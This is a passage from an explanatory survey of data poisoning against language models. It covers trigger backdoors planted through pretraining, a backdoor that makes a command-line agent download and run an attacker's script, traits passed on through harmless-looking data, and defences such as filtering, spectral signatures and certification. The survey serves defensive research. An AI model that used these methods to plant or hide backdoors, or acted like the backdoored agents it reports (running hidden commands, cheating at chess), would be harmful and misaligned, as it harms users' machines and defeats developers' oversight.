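For the first number, they scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the archived copies with short planted questions and answers and ran a standard extraction tool, which kept 71.9% of the planted text. Finally, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Length and repetition rules passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of those remaining, so 5.5% passed all the filters. Of pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, so most of the losses had little to do with the poison.

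At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus must try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts fail because the page takes no comments. An attacker who first looked for pages with comment sections would need only about 6,300 by the same figures. In practice the number would be higher, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments in a larger sample let visitors post without an account, and an archived page does not show whether the site blocks spam. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites and tested only one filtering pipeline, so their figure is a rough estimate of what gets through.

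Advertisements did not give attackers a workable way to poison pretraining text. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because browsers load advertisements by running code that Common Crawl's crawler does not run. When they reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run such code, most of the advertisements were in separate frames that a text extractor cannot read, and the little text that did appear came from the advertising platforms, not the advertisers.

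Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger string in 6.7%, but claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Poison is therefore most likely to reach a model when it is ordinary prose that makes a false or slanted claim.

To test what such claims do to a model, they pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave the favoured company's version of a sentence the higher probability. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model did so 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data removed most of this effect, bringing the figures to 54.0% and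 51.3%, but about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model.

### The number of documents a simple backdoor needs

Earlier work had measured pretraining poison as a share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor survived later alignment training even when only 0.001% of pretraining tokens were poisoned. If an attack's success depends on that share, large models are fairly safe, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison.

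Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in October 2025, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using a fixed amount of computing power well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. In each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They ran each configuration three times, for 72 models in total.

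Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. A perplexity increase of 50 already indicates visibly broken text.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, where the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training, but it failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, which made almost no difference to the attack's success.

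The timing within each run supports the same conclusion. Charts published with the study by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind it, show the backdoor appearing in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models once they have trained on a little over 100 poisoned documents. Runs with 500 poisoned documents reach that number earlier in training than runs with 250, and the backdoor appears correspondingly earlier.

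Clean text probably dilutes the poison so little because it does not contain the trigger, and so teaches the model little about what should follow the trigger. Ordinary mail left the toy spam filter's backdoor intact for the same reason. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

Gibberish was convenient because the team could measure it directly after pretraining. It is also about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can produce, since almost any output counts as success. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that the number of documents was never an attacker's main obstacle, because getting any document into the corpus is harder and an attacker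 with one guaranteed page could make it longer.

### Language switching, fine-tuning and decay

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run instead of pretraining from scratch. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how much poison went into a batch and how often those batches appeared. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting more of them in each batch made the attack less efficient, and the team suggests that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on the poison to learn the behaviour.

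In a related test, the model received a few batches made up entirely of poison at three points in its training. Four batches were enough whether it had already seen a quarter, half or nearly all of its clean data.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests with a trigger and refuse those without one. They mixed these examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones, and the amount of clean data had little effect on how often the attack succeeded. When they put the language-switching backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

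The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. On Llama, placing all the poison at the end of the run worked with 100 or more examples at a constant learning rate, but mostly failed when the learning rate decayed during training, because by then each step was too small to teach the model much. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore "near-constant" only within a given training recipe, and an outside attacker controls neither the learning rate nor the order of the data.

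Training on clean data after the poisoning weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the attack's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, and the pace depended on how the poisoned data had been spread out. In Llama, it fell almost to zero after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples.

A small stand-in for alignment training had a stronger effect. The team fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers, which cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. However, these examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what the backdoor does may not have any. Ordinary safety training would at least cover an obvious target like answering harmful requests.

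### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which Hu, Hu and colleagues published in October 2026, studied harmful behaviour and realistic post-training, both of which the gibberish experiments had left open. The target was a command-line agent, a model that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. Because the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, one planted command gives lasting control over what the victim's machine runs.

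The attacker in this study can only add documents to the pretraining corpus. The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. They then trained each model on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning on terminal commands and general instructions, DPO on safety preferences, and RLVR on command-line tasks.

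The experiment compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change saying that files in a certain location now require the command. A language model wrote both kinds, covering thousands of topics in dozens of styles, so that the link between trigger and command was the only constant.

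They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page or in a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without any action by the attacker.

The table shows the share of test prompts on which the model, after all three stages of clean post-training, produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

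| Model size | Company path, stated rule | Company path, transcript | Rare string, stated rule | Rare string, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it gives higher success rates than counting single tries. On a single try, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command 50.9% of the time for the company path and 1.8% of the time for the rare string. In the run where the rare string worked best, the agent wrote the command on 4% of tries. If the tries had been independent, about 73% of prompts would have had at least one success, but only 20% did. The backdoor evidently worked fairly often on some prompts and almost never on the rest.

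Clean post-training did very little to remove the backdoor. For the company path at 4 billion parameters, the attack's success rate averaged only 30.2% before fine-tuning, because the model had not yet been trained on the chat format used for the requests. Supervised fine-tuning, part of the training that made the model useful as an agent, raised it to 92.0%, and it was still 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RLVR.

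Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because on a standard set of command-line requests the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command after post-training and were about as capable as clean ones. The company trigger worked just as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text.

Hu and colleagues suggest that stated rules did much better than transcripts because the model learns a rule as something like a fact, which it can apply in any format and which clean training never contradicts. In their account, a transcript teaches the model to respond in a certain way in a certain format, and later chat training can overwrite that. The result fits this account, but the choice of formats may be a simpler explanation. The transcripts used 32 public chat formats, none of them the one the finished agent used, since an attacker would not know it. Transcripts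 in the agent's format might have done better, but the team did not report that comparison.

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% is also hard to attribute to the trigger alone. The company paths appeared in requests to set up a machine, and the paper's example asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was already a natural answer. The rare string appeared in unrelated shell tasks, from which the team had removed requests to download or install anything. The matched tests without a trigger also used those shell tasks, so it is unclear how often a poisoned agent would run the attacker's script for a setup request that did not mention the company. The distinction may not matter much for a real victim, because setup requests and company paths tend to occur together.

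Success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues, who used smaller models and a different kind of poison, saw the opposite trend after fine-tuning.

### Whether the count stays constant

At a poison rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough for the gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses, mostly with the rare string as the trigger. The next table shows results after RLVR for stated rules with that trigger, again counting at least one success in 32 tries. Each row is a single training run.

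| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |

Five further runs used 250 documents, across all three model sizes and both triggers, and none produced a single success.

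These numbers show that some backdoors need more than a few hundred documents. They are much weaker evidence on whether the number needed stays the same as models and datasets grow. Testing that requires keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while model and dataset size change, and the three runs with 50,000 documents come closest. Their results rise from 0.6% to 20.8% and then fall to 0.8% as the model grows. Much of this variation is probably chance, since three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the full dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The table includes only the highest of those three. At 1.7 billion parameters, 50,000 documents worked better than ten times as many did in a larger corpus.

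Comparing the two studies by number of documents can also mislead, because their documents differed greatly in length. Those in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, while those in the other study averaged about 200 (0.1% of 100 billion tokens, spread over 500,000 documents). Measured in tokens, the run with 2,500 short documents is the closer match to the gibberish experiments, with about 500,000 poisoned tokens against 420,000. That run produced a weak backdoor that fired on 1.4% of prompts, whereas a similar amount of poisoned text had reliably made models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish.

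The most likely reason for that difference is how much the model has to learn. For the gibberish backdoor, a model only needs to recognise the trigger and produce nonsense. The agent has to reproduce an exact command with an exact web address, in a chat format the poison never showed, while answering an unrelated request. This behaviour also has to survive three more stages of training, which the gibberish models never went through. Since both the behaviour and the post-training differed between the two studies, nobody yet knows how much each contributed. Running the gibberish backdoor through Hu and colleagues' post-training would help separate their effects.

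Developers can best treat the 250-document figure as a warning that a low poison rate does not guarantee safety, rather than as a threshold for all attacks. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues estimated, placing half a million documents through blog comments would take nearly 400 million attempts on random pages, or more than 12 million on pages known to have comments. An attacker who owned a site that developers already crawl would find it far easier.

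### Deliberate campaigns

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison image datasets and found none. In one dataset, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and it belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. Florian Tramèr, a member of the team, told IEEE Spectrum that there might not yet be enough incentive to poison datasets, but that advertisers could eventually have a strong one.

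Since then, people have begun openly trying to poison models. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted material. This material includes code with subtle logic errors, according to SC Media. Futurism reports that a source told The Register the members work for major American AI companies. Red Hot Cyber reports that there are five members and that the idea is based largely on Anthropic's October 2025 study, the one that found 250 documents were enough.

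That study supports the project less than its members seem to think. The 250 documents worked because they tied gibberish to a trigger that clean text never contained. Faulty code without a trigger is meant to cause general damage, and it has to compete with all the correct code in the corpus. In the experiments by Halder and colleagues described earlier, general damage shrank as the poison rate fell, so the project would need to supply a substantial share of the code that developers train on. None of the reports on Poison Fountain measures how much of its material any developer has collected, how much survived filtering, or whether any model got worse.

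Nightshade is a tool for artists who do not want AI companies to train on their work. It makes invisible changes to an image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong artistic style. It targets image generators but, like poisoned web text, is meant to reach models through scraped data. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* also describes "tarpits" such as Nepenthes, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages and mainly waste their time. The article concludes that nobody can show such methods to be widely effective, because AI companies clean their data before training and rarely discuss the methods.

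The clearest visible poisoning success so far came through live search. In June 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that the search engine's AI answers had said that President Trump had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit forum devoted to misleading AI had been spreading an invented story about Vice President Vance dying of the disease, and the AI appears to have combined it with other material. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which uses the same search answer as its example, reported that the forum had 46,000 followers by August.

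An AI search tool reads web pages when somebody asks a question and summarises them. A hoax on one of those pages can change the answer within hours without changing the model's weights, and the effect ends when the page disappears from the results. A model with poisoned weights would keep producing the claim with search switched off. Neither report describes testing for this, so the rabies story is evidence that search tools are easy to fool, but almost no evidence about training.

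The same caution applies to the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. Some observers suspect that the network is aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. A chatbot that cites one of these sites has usually found it through search. To show an effect on weights, researchers would need to find that a model repeats claims unique to the network even without search, and ideally compare it with a model trained on the same data minus those sites. Graf and colleagues' experiments make some effect plausible. When 0.001% of pretraining tokens favoured one company, their largest model preferred it 63.7% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. After fine-tuning, the gap narrowed to 2.3 percentage points, which would be very hard to detect in a commercial chatbot without a clean copy for comparison.

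## Screening training data and certifying what poison cannot change

A developer who cannot keep poison out of a dataset can still look for it before training. This is hard mainly because there may be very little to find. Suppose 100 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. A filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned.

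Discarding every flagged document would do little harm to pretraining, because quality filters already remove most web text. False alarms become a problem when someone has to read the flagged documents, for instance to find out who is behind an attack. At a minute each, that would take about 1,700 hours. Discarding false alarms also does harm if they are mostly one kind of text that the model needs. A developer who is willing to discard documents unread should care more about how much poison the filter misses. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a filter would have had to remove about 60% of the 250 to stop it.

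### Outlier and loss filters

The simplest filters score each training example by how unusual it looks and discard the highest-scoring few percent. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five of them on linear classifiers. The first measures an example's distance from the average of its class, and the second measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. The third trains a model on all the data and scores each example by its loss. The fourth measures how far an example lies outside the main directions in which the data vary, and the last measures its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

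In the nearest-centroid example, two planted points at 72 pull the average of class A to 12. The genuine points are then 12 away from the average and the planted ones 60 away, so a distance filter removes the planted points. A nearest-neighbour filter also removes them, because each has only one close neighbour. The nearest-neighbour filter fails if the attacker plants six points at the same spot, because each then has five neighbours at distance zero.

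Clustering poisoned points is less effective against the distance filters, because a few extra points barely move the average of a large class. Koh and colleagues therefore added the filters' limits as constraints in the attacker's optimisation and searched for the most harmful points that would still pass. For the loss filter, they first chose a faulty model they wanted training to produce, then looked for points that this model fits well.

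With 3% poison, new attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, despite defences that screened the training data. None of the older attacks tested got past those defences. The new attacks assumed an attacker with large advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure.

Filters do poorly on neural networks as well. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Witches' Brew* (2020), an outlier filter discarded 500 images and caught 248 poisoned ones, whereas random removal would have caught 200. For language models, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. Most filter settings found no poison, and the best one missed more than half.

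### Spectral signatures

A backdoor gives the defender something more specific to look for. Because the trigger alone predicts the attacker's label, a network learns to represent the trigger strongly, which separates the poisoned examples from the rest of their class in feature space. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used this separation to find the poisoned examples.

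The developer trains a network on all the data, including any poison. For each class, they take the feature vectors from a late layer, subtract their average, and find the top singular vector, which is the direction in which the features vary most. Each example's score is the square of its position along that direction. If the developer expects at most n poisoned examples, they discard the 1.5n examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

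If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned and the averages of the clean and poisoned features differ by $\Delta$, the covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term is extra variance along the line between the two groups. If each group has a variance of 1 in every direction and their averages are 12 apart, 5% poison adds $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 144 = 6.8$, which easily makes this the top direction. With 0.1% poison, the term adds only 0.14, which ordinary differences between images can hide. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group. The guarantee therefore requires a gap of about 11 standard deviations at 5% poison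 and 77 at 0.1%.

The tests used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. In one run with 250, the network misclassified 83.3% of images containing the trigger. The filter missed 24 poisoned images, but the retrained network misclassified only 0.2% of images containing the trigger, compared with 0.1% for a network trained without poison. In most runs the filter left fewer than a dozen poisoned images. The filter did not work on raw pixels, where the trigger is too faint.

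An attacker can suppress the signature. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) left some of the triggered images with their correct labels. The network then cannot rely on the trigger alone and must also use the rest of the image, so the poisoned images' features look more like those of clean images. The correct labels also weaken the backdoor, and the team compensated by using weaker triggers in training than at test time.

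With 150 mislabelled images in the training set, spectral signatures removed 98% of the poison from a BadNets attack but only 13% and 10% from two versions of the new attack. After retraining, those two backdoors still worked on 62% and 93% of triggered images. SPECTRE, a stronger related method, removed at least 96% of the poison from six earlier attacks but at most 7% from the two new versions. However, the disguise made one version less effective, so that it worked on only 76.5% of triggered images even without a defence, and both versions became easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images rose to about 1,000.

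Some attacks avoid detection without being designed to. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes tests with 100 poisoned images among 800, in which the defender knew the affected class and could discard 135 images. In most of these tests, the spectral signatures defense found none of the poisoned images.

### Deduplication and quality filters

Text pipelines delete near-copies, which makes it less effective for an attacker to post the same document in many places. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this would remove from three sites that serve junk to AI crawlers. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl captured 179 pages from a homemade maze that reused a small stock of text, but only 55 of them were distinct. The Nepenthes maze and Poison Fountain generate fresh text, and deduplication would remove only 16 of their 525 captures.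 Only 14 of the 525 came from Poison Fountain's own feed, so very little of the project's text had reached the archive by that route.

Some quality filters would remove little of its material. The team audited 164 of its code samples by hand and found errors in 66.5%, such as broken logic or calls to nonexistent functions. Yet 93.6% of the code they collected passed the filters used for the StarCoder2 code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Somebody would first have to upload the code to a public repository, where a training pipeline like StarCoder2's would collect it.

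Poisoned prose from the same service survived less often, with three text pipelines keeping between 0.1% and 50.8% of it. Most removals came from a rule requiring a minimum share of words to contain a letter, and that rule removes genuine technical documentation even more often. Learned classifiers did not help much either. One rated 42.6% of the poisoned prose good enough to keep, but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

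Zhang and colleagues also ran three published sets of poisoned data, with known effects on models, through the filters. The poisoned sets passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. A small format change raised the maze pages' survival rate in one pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters evidently respond to form, and they are not designed to check whether code runs correctly or a claim is true. Six language models asked to find the errors agreed only weakly to moderately with the human auditors. The team did not train any models on this material, so how much harm it would do is unknown.

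### Tracing a bad output to training items

Sometimes the first sign of poison is a bad output, and the developer wants to know which training items caused it. The parameter-shift formula for supervised learning gives an estimate. Removing item $i$ from $n$ training items moves the parameters by about $H^{-1}g_i/n$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that item's loss. If $g_{\text{bad}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the bad output, removing the item changes that loss by about

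$$\frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{bad}}^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Items with the largest positive scores did the most to make the output likely. Researchers call this method influence functions. For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is far too large to compute, so they approximate it. The method also requires a bad output to start from, and a developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger may never see one. An attacker can weaken the method by spreading the poison across many documents. If 250 documents plant a backdoor, 249 would probably do so too, so the estimated effect of removing any one of them may be too small to stand out.

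Matching text is simpler. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, for pages from the Nepenthes maze. They found one, and its timestamp matched a Common Crawl capture to the second. This approach fails for Poison Fountain, which generates new text for every request, so an investigator has to rely on records of which addresses the crawler visited.

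### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

All of these methods need poisoned data to differ from clean data in a recognisable way. In subliminal learning, a person reading the data would see nothing wrong. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it write something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) credits the discovery to Cloud and colleagues in 2025, who found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. The finding matters in practice because developers often train models on other models' output.

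The hidden trait can be a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, training on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess raised the student's rate of attempted cheating from 10.9% to 58.3% of games.

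Both results depended on favourable conditions. Teacher and student came from the same base model, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry far more information than the text alone. A text-only version of the French backdoor took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. The experiments also used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and restricting LoRA to certain layers strengthened the effect in several cases. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites work in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt at test time differed from the one used in training.

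Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that a teacher model can pass a preference to students that don't share its base model. They told the teacher to love a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and to answer everyday requests very briefly, then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Students from several other model families still acquired the preference. After training on the filtered answers from Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of answers to questions about its favourite religion, while models trained on clean data almost never did.

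The team tried 11 defences on the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. A language model that knew the target and the method flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, similar to the 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples that simpler filters had wrongly flagged. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the Catholicism figure only to 44%. In the Reagan test on GPT-4.1 Mini, filtering with spectral signatures worked no better than randomly deleting a tenth of the data, and the model named Reagan 78% of the time in both cases. On a conventional backdoor dataset, by contrast, two of these filters caught all the poisoned examples.

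The attacker in this study has much more control than someone posting web pages, because every example in the main experiments was poisoned. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, and 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A dishonest data vendor could supply that share of a fine-tuning set, but someone posting web pages could hardly supply that share of a pretraining set.

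In early work on detection, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the gradients from some subliminal data correlate with the direction in which the researchers had pushed the teacher's internal activity. This correlation may help auditors, but a real defender would not know that direction in advance.

### Partition aggregation

A certificate is a proof that an output cannot change as long as the attacker stays within a stated budget, so it does not depend on recognising poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains one by dividing the training data into $k$ parts, training one model on each, and taking a vote among the models. A hash of each item determines which part it goes to, so adding one item changes only one part.

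Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and 700 models vote "spam" while 300 vote "legitimate". One planted item can corrupt at most one model. In the worst case that model switches sides, which cuts the lead of 400 votes by two. After 200 planted items the vote is 500 to 500, so the certificate covers 200 items if the rule for breaking ties favours "spam" and 199 if it does not. In general, it covers

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{top}} - n_{\text{second}}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

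insertions or deletions, less the possible adjustment for ties. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because the old version may disappear from one part and the new one turn up in another. The certificate would therefore cover only about 100 altered items.

Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate for a given number of changes. The table's last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy was 50%.

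| Task | Parts | One model's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Using more parts raises the maximum certificate, which is half the number of parts. But each model trains on less data and makes more mistakes, which narrows the winning class's lead in the vote. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 50 images, and the vote is wrong more than half the time even without an attack.

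The results are much better if only the labels are suspect, because each model can then learn features from all the images and use labels only from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, this version tolerated 392 flipped labels with 89.0% accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the basic method by letting each small portion of the data contribute to several models. A later section covers certificates for reinforcement learning.

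For large language models, the loss of quality would be severe. The 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiments trained on about 260 billion tokens. A certificate against 250 planted documents needs at least 500 parts, even if every model votes the same way. Each part would hold about 520 million tokens, enough for a model of 26 million parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have to run all 500 models for every answer, and free-text answers are rarely identical, which makes them hard to count as votes. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so that untouched parts always give the same model, and this is hard to achieve on thousands of chips.

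### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training item can affect the result of training. Its original purpose was to protect the people whose records are in the data. The strength of the guarantee depends on a privacy budget, which papers usually write as $\varepsilon$ and which is $b$ here, because $\varepsilon$ already stands for the poison rate. If datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one item, then for any set $S$ of possible trained models,

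$$P\big(M(D') \in S\big) \;\le\; e^{b}\, P\big(M(D) \in S\big)$$

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) applies this to an attacker by treating the poisoned dataset as the result of changing one item at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by at most $e^b$, so $m$ changes multiply it by at most $e^{mb}$.

The guarantee therefore weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned items grows. If clean training has a 0.1% chance of producing a model with some harmful behaviour and the budget $b$ is 1, one poisoned item can raise that chance to at most 0.27%, three can raise it to at most 2%, and five to at most 15%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Keeping the chance near 1% against 250 poisoned documents would require a budget of about 0.01.

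In practice, language models use far larger budgets and still lose a lot of accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 79.5% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 48.3% with a budget of 8. At that budget, a single poisoned item can multiply a probability by nearly 3,000, so there is almost no formal protection against poisoning.

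Private fine-tuning also leaves the pretraining data unprotected. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained privately from the start, but it performs worse than comparable nonprivate models. Private training caps each example's gradient and adds noise, which may hinder real attacks more than the worst-case bound suggests, but a developer would have to test this rather than rely on the proof.

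### Provenance, guidance and law

Knowing where data came from can help when its content shows no sign of poisoning. The hashes that protect image datasets from attackers who buy lapsed domains also work for a frozen snapshot of any dataset, and a digital signature also shows who vouched for that version. Neither helps if the poison was already in the snapshot or if the signer is the attacker. After an attack, though, a snapshot still lets the developer search the exact data that each model trained on.

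A source allow-list, which admits data only from approved sites or suppliers, keeps out most strangers but makes the dataset smaller and less varied. Strangers can still post comments on approved sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined this route. Developers can also block known sources of poison. Zhang and colleagues note that members of Reddit communities had publicly disclosed all three junk sites that Common Crawl captured.

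A useful record of model-generated data includes the model that wrote it and the instructions that model was given. The Phantom Transfer attack used a system prompt that does not appear in the finished dataset, so a buyer who sees only the answers has little evidence of the poisoning. A dishonest vendor could falsify the record, but a developer who generates the data in-house would not need to trust a vendor.

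Governments have started to ask for such records. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies issued guidance on AI data security. According to ExecutiveGov, it advises federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and private companies to verify the provenance of data when they collect it and to run quality controls.

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. According to Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, Article 10 requires developers to check the origin and collection of their data, and Article 15(5) requires systems to resist attempts to manipulate training data. Neither article specifies how many poisoned examples a system must withstand. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those built into regulated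 products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the date that binds a developer depends on the amended text.

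## Poisoned fine-tuning examples, preference labels and reward models

Fine-tuning and preference datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so one contributor can supply a noticeable share of them. Sanderson and colleagues used 4,500 refusal examples, and one contractor could write 1% of that, or 45 examples, in an afternoon. How much harm a contributor can do depends on the training objective, because a bad example or label changes the model differently under each one.

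### What each stage optimises

For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss falls as the model copies the example answer more closely, so whoever writes that answer decides what the model learns to imitate.

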